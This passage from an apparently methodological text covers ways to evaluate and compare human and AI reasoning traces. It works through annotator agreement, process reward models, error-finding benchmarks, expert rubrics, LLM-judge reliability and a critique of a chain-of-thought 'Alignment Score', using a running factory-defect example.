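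For the factory, the more important difference is that only the Elements of Thought include a label for assumptions. With any of the other sets, a labeller could label the AI's whole argument correctly without marking its worst mistake. Those sets are better suited to studying how a reasoner works through a problem, such as whether it checks its results, than to finding where two arguments diverge.

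Using the Elements of Thought on an AI requires a rule for what labellers count as an assumption or a concept. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the AI's counterpart of an assumption as its inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that shape what it learns, and the counterpart of a concept as its learned representations. Neither appears in a trace, so labellers can mark only what the text states or what its argument requires. The guidelines should include this limit because otherwise one labeller will mark sentences while another speculates about training.

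### Checking that labellers agree

Two people should label the same units separately before anyone relies on the results. Suppose coders A and B mark which of 100 steps contain an assumption. Both mark the same 15 steps, A alone marks 8 others, B alone marks 7 others, and neither marks the remaining 70.

They agree on 85 steps, so raw agreement is 85%. Much of that would happen by chance, since both coders leave most steps unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

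κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder marked the same number of steps but picked them at random. A marked 23 steps and B marked 22. By chance they would both mark 0.23 × 0.22, or 5.06%, of steps and both leave 0.77 × 0.78, or 60.06%, unmarked, so pₑ is 65.12%. Kappa is then (0.850 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651), or about 0.57, which means the coders achieved about 57% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

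The coders marked 23 and 22 steps as assumptions, but they agree on only half of the 30 steps that either of them marked. An evaluator who reported only the number of assumptions would miss this disagreement. Kappa also falls as a label gets rarer. If the coders had both marked 5 steps and both left 80 unmarked, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.31.

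The published figures for the other label sets are higher. Li and colleagues labelled 7,067 sentences by hand and compared four language models' labels with their own. GPT-5 agreed most closely, with a kappa of 0.83, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest kappa, at 0.76. A model can have a high overall kappa and still apply one label poorly. Monitoring takes up only about 1% to 2% of the tokens in the open reasoning models' traces, so GPT-5 could mislabel much of it with little effect on its overall kappa.

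For Bloom's levels, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 between two people, and 0.92 and 0.91 between each of them and the labelling model, Llama 3.3 70B. These figures measure agreement only on the labels, because Llama had already divided the reasoning into steps. The only check on that division was one researcher's inspection of 50 samples. If Llama tends to start a new step where the kind of thinking obviously changes, the steps will be easy to label, and agreement on the whole procedure would be lower. One of the two people was an author of the study, and the authors trained the other.

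Research on reliability with Paul and Elder's framework has concerned rating a piece of work as a whole rather than labelling its parts. *Refining a Critical Thinking Rubric for Engineering* (2010) describes a holistic rubric based on the framework, the difficulty of training engineering faculty to use it, and a first trial on work from an introductory course. Raters who agree on a holistic rating may still label the parts differently.

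Raters also have to agree on how to apply Paul and Elder's standards, which the Foundation for Critical Thinking's *Using Intellectual Standards to Assess Student Reasoning* treats as a separate dimension from the elements. *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* uses human-coded student essays to compare ways of scoring with language models, but its rubric follows a progression of skills.

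An evaluator who adopts the eight elements should therefore measure agreement from scratch, with a separate kappa for each element. The evaluator should also test speech and AI text separately, because a labeller who is reliable on tidy AI prose may struggle with a rambling transcript.

### People and models on the same 30 problems

The study by Kargupta and colleagues is the largest test of part-by-part comparison so far. A later revision covers about 192,000 model traces, most from 16 open text models and the rest from an audio model and a curated collection of image problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

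For the human comparison, the researchers wrote 30 problems that need no expertise: ten story problems with a calculation, ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten case analyses with competing interests. They recruited 240 people through Prolific, and each person solved an average of 5.7 problems while thinking aloud. After removing 19 transcripts that were nearly empty or not in English, the researchers had 1,346 traces from 236 people. They compared these with one trace per problem from each of 15 text models.

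GPT-4.1 labelled all the traces. For each of the 28 elements, the researchers gave the model a definition, signs to look for and examples. The model marked the relevant spans and scored each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

Longer traces contain more elements, and the models wrote longer traces than people did, with a median of 475 words against 326. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each score by log 368 / log *w*, where *w* is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median over all traces. This raises the scores of a median-length human trace by only 2% and lowers those of a median-length model trace by only 4%, so it may leave some of the effect of length in place.

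The validation against humans is limited for a study of this size. Two annotators scored traces from an earlier pilot with 18 participants, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores for each element. They used these scores to improve GPT-4.1's instructions over several rounds, with the same annotators reviewing its output. That is a sensible way to write instructions, but the researchers don't report how often the final labels for the 1,346 traces match human ones.

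They do report an agreement statistic for another task, in which two people and GPT-4.1 judged which elements a research paper addresses. The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency between raters, was 0.593 for the average of the three raters. The standard conversion gives only about 0.33 for a single rater. GPT-4.1 then labelled all 1,598 papers alone. It marked 54% as targeting verification and 13% as targeting self-awareness, though the search terms partly determined which papers were in the sample.

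### What the labels showed

Models scored higher than people on 25 of the 28 elements. The largest difference the researchers highlight was in sequential organisation (putting steps in order), where models averaged 1.82 and people 1.09. People scored higher on context awareness (0.62 against 0.51) and self-awareness (0.86 against 0.80). The remaining element, spatial organisation, was almost absent from both.

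The more interesting results come from separating traces that led to correct answers from those that did not, with GPT-4.1 as the judge of correctness:

| Element (scale 0 to 2) | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
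| Evaluation of progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

People's reasoning usually became less coherent when they went wrong, while models' reasoning stayed almost as coherent. On the case analyses, GPT-4.1 labelled coherence as fully present in 99% of model traces and 54% of human ones, and coherence had almost no association with correctness in the models. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models produce locally consistent text by default, which hides failures from readers. A well-organised argument from an AI is therefore weak evidence that the argument is right.

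Other factors may explain part of the gap. A three-point scale may be too coarse to separate coherent text from fluent text that only seems coherent. GPT-4.1 also judged both coherence and correctness, so any feature of a trace that biases its judgments could raise both scores. Some of the incorrect human traces may come from participants who made little effort. Still, the human difference is more than four times the models', and the practical warning would hold even if these problems explained part of the gap.

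Verification was a better sign of correctness in the models, scoring 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones. Models checked themselves less as problems became more open. Between story problems and case analyses, their verification score fell by 0.76, while people's fell by 0.16. Self-awareness fell by 0.16 in models and rose by 0.12 in people. This is a problem for anyone who wants help with a decision like the factory's, where no calculation can confirm the answer.

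The human lead in self-awareness deserves some caution. The definition concerns a reasoner's knowledge and abilities, and remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems" fit it well. But the researchers also show the label on a participant's comment about why a friend's slow replies to texts hurt. That comment is mostly about feelings, which the problem prompts by beginning "You feel disconnected from a close friend".

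The results have also changed between versions. In 2025, the researchers compared a small set of traces that people had labelled by hand. Abstraction was strongly present in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the model traces, and self-awareness in 49% and 19%. The revision used different problems and had GPT-4.1 label the traces. Models then scored higher than humans on abstraction (0.79 to 0.49), and the gap in self-awareness had almost closed. Findings about single elements may depend heavily on who labels the traces and which traces they label.

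Because GPT-4.1 marked where each element occurred, Kargupta and colleagues could also study the order of the elements. They linked elements that followed, contained or coincided with each other, and looked for the sequences most associated with correct answers. On algorithmic and diagnosis problems, the most successful sequence began with picking out the relevant details, but models most often started working towards a solution immediately.

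The researchers then turned the successful sequences into written instructions and tested them on 15 models. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3% in the five most capable models and fell by 3.6 percentage points in the five weakest. The capable models gained the most on dilemmas, at 18.8 points. This is some evidence that the labels capture something useful. However, the instructions also contained concrete advice for each type of problem, which may have helped regardless of the order.

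People's habit of leaving practised steps unsaid lowers their scores on most elements, so the models' lead on 25 of them is poor evidence that people reason less thoroughly. The habit can't easily explain the elements on which people lead. It also doesn't explain the coherence result, which compares people with other people. Someone who knows how to solve a problem probably skips more steps than someone who is lost, which should make correct speech look less coherent, not more. However, struggling speakers hesitate and start again, and transcripts preserve this, which may make their reasoning look less coherent. Asking some participants to type their reasoning would help separate the effects of speaking from those of thinking.

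## Judging whether each step is sound

A label can record that the factory's AI assumed the camera made no difference, but not that the assumption was bad. To judge that, an evaluator applies the standard of soundness, comparing each step with the rules of arithmetic, the factory's records or an expert's checklist rather than with the analyst's reasoning.

### Four questions about a step

A judge of soundness could be asking whether a step is true, whether it follows from what came before, whether it is relevant, or whether it advances the task. The answers often differ. Suppose the old camera missed three in five bad parts, so the true defect rate was 5% all along, and the AI wrote these steps:

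| Step | Is the conclusion true? | Does it follow? | Is it relevant? | Does it advance the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera made no difference, so the parts must have got worse. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The supplier changed this week, so its parts are out of tolerance. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by luck |
| The rate went from 2% to 5%, so it more than doubled. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The new contract runs for two years, so it covers next summer. | Yes | Yes | No | No |

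Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the field and sorted its criteria into a slightly different four:

- Groundedness: the step agrees with the question and any documents that came with it. This is narrower than truth. If the production log wrongly showed the old camera still in use, a step that repeated the log would be grounded but false.
- Validity: the step contains no error of logic or calculation.
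- Coherence: earlier steps supply what this one needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained the 42.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct answer. Relevance mostly belongs here.

Coherence is the criterion most likely to catch an unstated assumption, because the inference depends on a premise that is missing from the trace. PRMBench, a benchmark that the survey covers, has an error category for missing critical premises or assumptions. But Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence the most subjective of the four criteria, since people disagree about which obvious steps a reasoner may skip.

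Many scoring schemes merge these questions. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) had a language model mark each step of a question-answering agent as good or bad, and told it to mark a step bad if it only restated something. The third step in the table would therefore get the same mark as a false one. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) instructs its judge to give four separate marks from 1 to 5, but to lower the factuality mark for both invented facts and unsupported assumptions. An evaluator needs separate answers to tell a person what is wrong with a step.

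Mechanical checks, where they exist, are better than opinion. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends verifying arithmetic, running proof checkers and replaying an agent's tool calls before asking whether a step seems plausible. In the factory example, a calculator can check the arithmetic about the old camera, but finding out whether the camera really missed that many bad parts takes a test on the factory floor.

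### Finding the first error

The best-known human labels come from PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People marked steps in AI solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or, in ambiguous cases, neutral. The dataset has about 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems, which suggests that labelling every step is expensive.

Researchers use such labels to train process reward models, which score the latest step in a solution given the problem and the steps before it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines this score as the probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model, by contrast, scores only the complete solution. Developers use both kinds to choose among several answers and to reward models during training.

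ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the earliest mistake in a solution, or recognise that there isn't one. It has 3,400 solutions to problems that range from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads, and human experts marked the first error in each, if there was one. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions where the model finds the exact step and the share of correct solutions that it recognises as correct. A model that accepted every solution would get 0% on the flawed ones and therefore an F1 of 0.

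*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 67.5 for a 14-billion-parameter process reward model, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.8 for a 4-billion-parameter model. These models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the scores are better evidence of what judges that are cheap to run can do than of what the strongest models can do.

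Small models find the first error in a solution much more often than guessing would, but they still miss most first errors on hard problems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two small models on 200 flawed solutions from each of several parts of ProcessBench. The models found the first error in 52% and 49% of the school problems, but in only 33% and 32% of the hardest olympiad set. Guessing from a step's position alone would have found about 20%.

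Finding the first error is also harder than judging steps in general. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The researchers suggest that one early mistake makes many later steps wrong, and that a judge can easily notice a problem without seeing where it began.

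There is less evidence from outside mathematics and tool use. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) includes a test on 450 medical reasoning traces, half of which contain an error that the researchers inserted. The researchers therefore know where each error is, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one a model would make by itself. Lee and Hockenmaier list medicine and law among the fields that still need good step-level tests.

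### What happens after the first error

Suppose the AI writes that the camera made no difference, that the parts must therefore have got worse, and that the plant should investigate the supplier. The first step is wrong. The second follows from the first but is false, so one labeller could reasonably mark it correct and another incorrect. The third is sensible advice, but it rests on the false second step. Gadetsky and colleagues define their labels by the position of the first error because what counts as correct may become ambiguous after that point. Annotators for PRM800K also stopped at the first error.

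Labelling that stops at the first error misses any later recovery. The AI might continue: "But the new camera is more sensitive, so I can't rule it out." Kim and colleagues kept labelling after errors because an agent that has searched for the wrong thing can issue a better query. PRMBench also requires finding every error, not just the first, according to *GPRM* (2026). Lee and Hockenmaier warn that older metrics handle self-correction badly and may give a correction a low score because it contradicts earlier steps.

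Gan and colleagues model recovery directly. At any point, the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. Each new step has a "break" probability of spoiling valid reasoning and a "repair" probability of resolving an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t* is

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × (1 − breakₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁) × repairₜ

If the AI's claim about the camera has a break probability of 0.4, the probability that the reasoning is valid after it is 0.6. If the AI retracts the claim in the next step, and that step has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, this probability rises to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.93. Without repair, it would fall to 0.57.

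Removing repair lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 68.9% when the scores were used to choose which partial solutions to continue, but it lowered the ProcessBench score only from 65.8 to 64.5. The smaller drop is unsurprising because ProcessBench tests for the first error, so understanding later steps adds little to the score.

### Estimating a step's worth from its continuations

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers estimate them. They stop a solution after a given step, have a model finish it many times, and count how often the completions reach the known correct answer. If 8 of 10 succeed, the step gets a score of 0.8. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these labels, which measure a step's value, from labels that measure its local correctness.

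The two can differ greatly. Suppose dropping the supplier is the right decision for the factory. Most completions that start from "the camera made no difference" would reach that decision, so the AI's worst mistake would get an excellent score. A careful step that begins a difficult line of inquiry might get a poor score, because the model often fails to finish the inquiry.

Correct answers come from flawed reasoning often enough that it matters whether each step is sound. Lee and Hockenmaier report that ProcessBench found errors in 51.8% of the correct-answer solutions to its hardest olympiad problems. Kim and colleagues report that for five question-answering systems, 22% to 40% of correct answers came after at least one flawed step, though a language model did the labelling.

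An ablation by Gan and colleagues also shows that a step's value differs from its correctness. A version of their model that learned only from final answers chose among complete solutions almost as well as the full version (74.2% accuracy against 74.4%), but scored 56.2 against 65.8 on ProcessBench. Value estimates therefore work reasonably well for picking answers but poorly for telling an analyst which step to distrust. They also require a known correct answer, which the factory doesn't have.

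### Expert rubrics

When a problem has several defensible answers, experts can write a rubric that lists what good reasoning should include or avoid. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. A second expert reviewed each rubric. Every criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a trace scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones.

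A rubric for the factory might have four criteria:

- Considers whether the new camera catches more defects (+3).
- Asks for measurements of the old supplier's parts (+2).
- Mentions the cost of changing supplier again (+1).
- Treats the timing as proof (−3).

Suppose the AI mentions the cost, ignores the camera and the old parts, and treats the timing as proof. Its score is the weight it satisfies divided by the total weight, which is 1/9, or 11 out of 100. If it made no claim about the timing, it would also satisfy the last criterion and score 4/9, or 44, even though it still missed the camera. Because a rubric score depends heavily on the weights, an evaluator should report which criteria failed as well as the total.

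MoReBench tested whether its rubrics favored one side of each dilemma. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the arguments for the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 (higher is better), a difference that was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, and similar averages could hide individual rubrics that favor opposite sides.

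The 2025 models in the study satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that results like the 48% reflect the test more than the models. By their count, 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general, and rewriting them raised model scores by an average of 18.4 points. An overly narrow criterion can penalise a good argument for leaving out the one point the rubric's writer had in mind.

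Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics. For 100 cases, the rubrics of three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the human-written ones, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. They take this as evidence that the models can identify the relevant considerations but don't include them all in one answer.

The smaller models in the same experiment weaken that conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. Either listing considerations is easy, or the judge was generous in matching them. Either way, the measure is little evidence of whether a model can weigh one consideration against another. The objection to narrow criteria is much stronger, and it applies to any rubric an evaluator might write for the factory.

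HealthBench, a medical benchmark, also checks answers against lists of criteria. MoReBench notes that benchmarks of this kind tend to favour long answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families on MoReBench, the smallest model scored highest, probably because it wrote out more of its thinking. MoReBench therefore offers a second score that adjusts for length, but the adjustment is crude. A model whose traces average 2,000 characters needs twice the raw score of one that averages 1,000 to get the same adjusted score.

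### How far to trust an LLM judge

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of steps, so most of these studies use an LLM judge. The checks against human labels are much smaller than the studies that rely on them:

| Source | Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Research team and QwQ-32B | 50 trajectories | 84% agreement on steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Research team and Qwen3-32B, one judgement | 75 solutions, 788 steps | 76% agreement on steps |
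| Rahman and colleagues | Research team and Qwen3-32B, majority of 16 judgements | The same 788 steps | 89% agreement on steps |
| *MoReBench* | One human grader and GPT-5 | 7,176 pairs of a response and a criterion | F1 of 77.5 |

Only MoReBench reports how well people agree with each other, with a kappa of 0.75 between two experts. The researchers picked one of the two at random as the standard, so even an ideal judge would have scored below 100. MoReBench's F1, unlike ProcessBench's, combines missed and false matches. The 77.5 is GPT-5's lowest result across several groups of responses. In the other two studies, members of the research team provided the human labels, and the reported figures don't correct for chance.

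A high overall figure can also hide poor agreement on the steps that matter most. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 re-label 500 steps, and it agreed with QwQ-32B on 80.6% of them (kappa 0.61). On final answers, kappa was 0.82. On the 50 steps that contained only reasoning, the two models agreed 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12, barely better than chance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds useful information.

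The 84% from the human audit is almost no evidence about pure reasoning steps, which make up only 0.5% of the training data. That data averages about 3.5 steps per trajectory, so a typical sample of 50 trajectories would have about 173 steps, perhaps one of them pure reasoning. An evaluator of the factory's AI would score little besides pure reasoning steps, and so shouldn't rely on the 84%.

LLM judges also have known biases. Rahman and colleagues found that a judge that could see the correct final answer tended to approve flawed steps that led to it and reject sound steps in solutions that went wrong. Seeing the answer may still help on balance. Models trained on labels made with the answer scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, above the 63.9 for single judgements made without it but below the 67.5 for majority votes. Kim and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the correct answer, so their labels could have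 the bias that Rahman and colleagues found. In the factory, a judge who knows that the supplier's parts are bad may accept the argument from timing too readily.

When an evaluator compares people with AI, a model used as a judge may also favor its own output. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The study covered whole pieces of work, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for single steps. But a judge from the same model family as the factory's AI could easily mark the analyst down. The evaluator should use a judge from another family, remove names and formatting, and have people score a sample from each side separately.

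A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a judge will do well elsewhere. Liu and colleagues report that reward models often perform worse when the subject, difficulty or format changes. A judge can be good at one criterion and poor at another. Lee and Hockenmaier found that the ability to judge validity correlated strongly with the ability to judge coherence, but only weakly with the ability to judge groundedness.

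### Combining step scores

Once each step has a score, the evaluator may want one number for the whole trace. The mean, the minimum and the product are all common choices, and they can disagree. Let each score be the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are:

| Trace | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
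| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| B, cut into two steps | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Trace A has the higher mean and product, and B has the higher minimum. If a coarser cutting rule merges B's steps into two and the judge still gives each one 0.80, B has the higher product too, although its text hasn't changed.

The product has the clearest meaning because, in the model that Gadetsky and colleagues use, it is the probability that the trace contains no error. The same scores also give the probability that the first error falls at a particular step. For the last step of A, this is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.34. But the product tends to be lower for longer traces, and an error lowers it even if the reasoner later fixes that error.

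A trace with 19 perfect steps and one fatal error still has a mean step score of 0.95, and a reasoner can raise the mean by adding trivial true statements. Rahman and colleagues tried a training reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The minimum step score suits an argument in which every step is necessary, since padding can't raise it. However, one mistake by the judge can give a good trace a low score, and a failed side remark lowers the score as much as a failed premise.

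For the factory, knowing which necessary step is weakest is more useful than any of the three totals, because the analyst can do far more with "the claim about the camera has no support" than with a total of 0.51.

### Purposes and values

These checks work best for steps that could be true or false, and a purpose is neither. The analyst wants fewer bad parts and the AI aims for a lower reported rate, and no measurement could show that either aim is incorrect. However, a statement about someone's purpose can be wrong. For example, "The plant manager wants a lower reported rate" is a factual claim, which the evaluator can check by asking the manager.

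To judge the purpose, the evaluator can ask whether it is clear, whether the person would endorse it on reflection, whether it conflicts with their other goals, and whether the later steps serve it. An AI that states the goal of fewer bad parts but then discusses only the reported rate fails the last test, even if the goal is good.

The choice of purpose also changes the scores of other steps. Suppose the AI proposes putting the old camera back. If the true defect rate is 5%, this would return the reported rate to 2%, which would fully serve the AI's purpose but let more bad parts reach customers. The evaluator therefore has to settle on the purpose before scoring relevance or progress. Otherwise, an AI that works towards the wrong goal can score highly at every step.

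When a reasoning step depends on values, one option is to state the value system in advance and score how well the reasoning applies it. A companion set to MoReBench does this with 150 scenarios across five ethical theories. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian reasoning, which judges acts by duties, and 56.7% on Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. The lower score means that models were worse at applying contractarianism, not that they hold worse values.

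Majority voting is also not justified for value judgements. Sixteen judgements of a calculation are better than one because they can converge on a right answer, but sixteen judgements of how many bad parts a customer should tolerate only show what the judge tends to prefer. If labellers disagree about a value, the evaluator should record the disagreement rather than treat it as noise.

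## Comparing a person's reasoning with an AI's

A soundness check would mark the AI's claim about the camera as unsupported, but it wouldn't show whether the analyst believes the same thing. An evaluator has to compare the two records to find out. One approach turns each whole chain of steps into a list of numbers and measures how far apart the lists are. The other compares the chains part by part, matching the analyst's sources with the AI's sources and her assumptions with the AI's assumptions. Both approaches measure similarity, which is only sometimes what the evaluator wants to measure.

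### The Alignment Score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, propose a whole-chain measure called the Alignment Score. It compares a model's chain of thought with a reference chain that is meant to represent the reasoning people prefer. The calculation relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a language model that reads two statements and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. It has five steps:

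1. Write both chains as the same number of short statements, ending with the conclusion.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair of statements within each chain. Three statements make three pairs, four make six, and five make ten.
3. Calculate the entropy of each pair, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summing over the three probabilities. Entropy is 0 bits if the NLI model is certain and about 1.58 bits if it finds all three relations equally likely.
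4. Divide each entropy by the total for its chain, so that each chain's values add up to 1.
5. Measure the difference D between the two lists with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and report (1 − D) × 100.

If r is the reference's list, p the model's list and m the average of the two, then

D = ½ Σ r log₂(r/m) + ½ Σ p log₂(p/m)

D is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when no pair has weight in both. Suppose the three pairs in a reference chain have entropies of 0.16, 0.80 and 0.64 bits, and those in a model's chain have 0.48, 0.48 and 0.24. Dividing each entropy by its chain's total gives 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 for the reference and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 for the model. D is then 0.098, and the score is 90.

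Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,024 multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, with reference chains of one to four steps before the conclusion. The models are old by now; the latest is a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Average scores ranged from 76 for Falcon-7B-Instruct to 84 for DeepSeek-R1, with standard deviations of about 16. Across the eight models, the average score correlated at 0.88 with results on MATH (competition mathematics), 0.87 with MMLU (general knowledge) and 0.83 with GPQA (graduate-level science). Wang and colleagues conclude that the score can provide a reliable signal of overall reasoning quality, but the formula and the detailed results both give reasons to doubt that.

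### Checking the formula

Entropy measures how spread out the NLI model's probabilities are, regardless of which label is most likely, so a near-certain contradiction gets the same score as a near-certain entailment. For example, the entropy is about 0.16 bits whether the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 or 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01.

This can give a self-contradicting chain a perfect score. For example, each statement in the reference might follow from the one before: all of the delivered parts are out of tolerance, so most of them are, so some of them are. The chain being scored might contradict itself: the old camera caught every bad part, it caught two in five, and it caught none. If the NLI model is 98% sure of its verdict on every pair and splits the rest evenly, both chains have three entropies of 0.16. Each list of entropies becomes three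 values of one third, so D is 0 and the score is 100. Three unrelated sentences would also score 100 if the NLI model were equally sure that each pair was neutral.

Dividing by the total also discards the amount of uncertainty in a chain, so the score depends only on how that uncertainty is distributed. A chain with 1.5 bits for every pair, where the NLI model can barely classify how any two statements relate, also ends up with three values of one third.

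*Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, included a separate check for contradictions. It counted how often the last step contradicted the conclusion, along with three other kinds of error, and estimated how strongly each lowered the score. Contradiction had a coefficient of 0.23, compared with 1.50 for repetition and 0.76 for changes of topic. A weak effect would be expected if entropy can't measure contradictions. The 2026 version still counts repetition and topic changes, but not contradictions.

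The score also doesn't depend on what the chains are about, because the NLI model compares each statement only with others in the same chain. The 2026 paper's opening illustration pairs a reference about lightning and thunder with answers about why ice floats. In the factory example, the analyst's argument from measurements and the AI's argument from dates could get a score of 100 even if they shared no facts.

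The score has a different problem with chains that have only one step before the conclusion. These chains contain a single pair of statements, so the calculation divides one entropy by itself. Both lists then contain only the number 1, D is 0, and every chain should score exactly 100. However, Wang and colleagues report averages of 75 to 82 for these chains, with standard deviations of 25 to 29. They acknowledge that one-step chains have too little structure to be informative and call them a "trivial lower-bound regime", but the printed formula gives them the highest possible score. The calculation behind the results must therefore differ from the printed one. The researchers have released their code, which is worth reading before using the score.

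The one-step scores also affect the main correlations, because the published averages include them but leave out the four-step chains. Recalculating the averages from chains of two, three and four steps lowers the correlation with MATH from 0.88 to 0.81, and the correlations with GPQA and MMLU both to 0.74.

Finally, the two chains need the same number of statements so that their lists are the same length. Wang and colleagues told each model to copy an example's style and exact number of steps, so the score partly measures how well a model follows instructions. An analyst thinking aloud can't be expected to produce exactly four short sentences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that free-form explanations need extra processing before the score can apply to them.

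### Scores, accuracy and preference

The Alignment Score barely separates good reasoners from bad ones. On three-step chains, Falcon-7B-Instruct answered 23% of questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions, and its Alignment Score was 73. GPT-4o answered 93% correctly and scored 79. This six-point gap is small, since the standard deviation for each model is about 13. In a follow-up on newer models, GPT-5 scored 78.6, almost the same as GPT-3.5's 78.5, although their accuracy was 94% and 75%. The high correlations are based on only eight averages, and the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.88 would run from roughly 0.46 to 0.98.

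Wang and colleagues also tested whether choosing chains by their Alignment Score improves answers. Their baseline was majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. Picking the chain with the highest Alignment Score instead raised the average score by 8.0 points and accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Another method picked the best-aligned chain among those that gave the majority answer, and its accuracy was 0.38 percentage points above the baseline. This method gives the same answer as majority voting, except perhaps when there is a tie, so the 0.38-point gain is probably random variation between runs, and the 0.57-point gain isn't much larger.

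The evidence that the score tracks readability is somewhat better. An LLM judge compared the best-aligned chains with ordinary ones from majority voting and rated the aligned chain more readable in 45.5% of cases and less readable in 22.5%, with ties in the rest. The preference held with three judges and three NLI models. The researchers present this as a match with human preferences, but no people took part. The printed instructions also tell the judge what produced each chain, which could bias it. One published counterexample concerns which animals cope best after a grassland fire. The chain with the higher Alignment Score adds a claim about ground nests that the conclusion doesn't need, and the judge preferred the other chain.

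The references also come from a model. A strong model wrote several chains for each question, the researchers discarded those with wrong answers, and a second model ranked the rest. People inspected a random 5% of the selected chains. The Alignment Score therefore measures how closely one model's reasoning resembles a filtered sample of another's. Nobody has yet shown that it works for comparing a person with an AI.

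The absolute scores also mean little. At three steps, GPT-3.5 scored 31 in the 2025 version and 79 in the 2026 version, after the researchers changed the divergence, the questions and the references. A fixed reference can also penalise caution. In an example from the 2025 version, GPT-4 replied that it could not confirm that 75% of the planets are mainly rock, because the context contained no data on this. Wang and colleagues call the answer reasonable but say that such caution lowers the score.

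Two changes would remove the worst faults. Comparing the three probabilities directly, instead of converting them to entropies, would distinguish entailment from contradiction. Applying the NLI model to pairs of statements, one from the analyst's chain and one from the AI's, would take into account what the statements say. An evaluator who made both changes would be close to comparing the reasoning part by part.

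### Comparing element by element

Dasgupta and colleagues suggest tracking shared sources and conflicting inferences but give no formulas. Simple counts are enough to try the idea on the factory. Suppose the analyst and the AI fill in the same form, more fully than before, and the evaluator sorts their entries:

| Element | Both | Analyst only | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Defect log, delivery dates | Part measurements, design limits | Last year's defect reports |
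| Assumptions | The old supplier's parts were better; the machines ran as usual | The measured parts are typical | The new camera made no difference |
| Inferences | The supplier change raised the rate; the plant should drop the supplier | None | None |

The person's reasoning and the AI's share two of five sources, an overlap of 0.40, and two of four assumptions, an overlap of 0.50. Neither of the two inferences conflicts, so agreement on inferences is 1.00. The three figures average 0.63.

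That average moves in the wrong direction when the reasoning changes:

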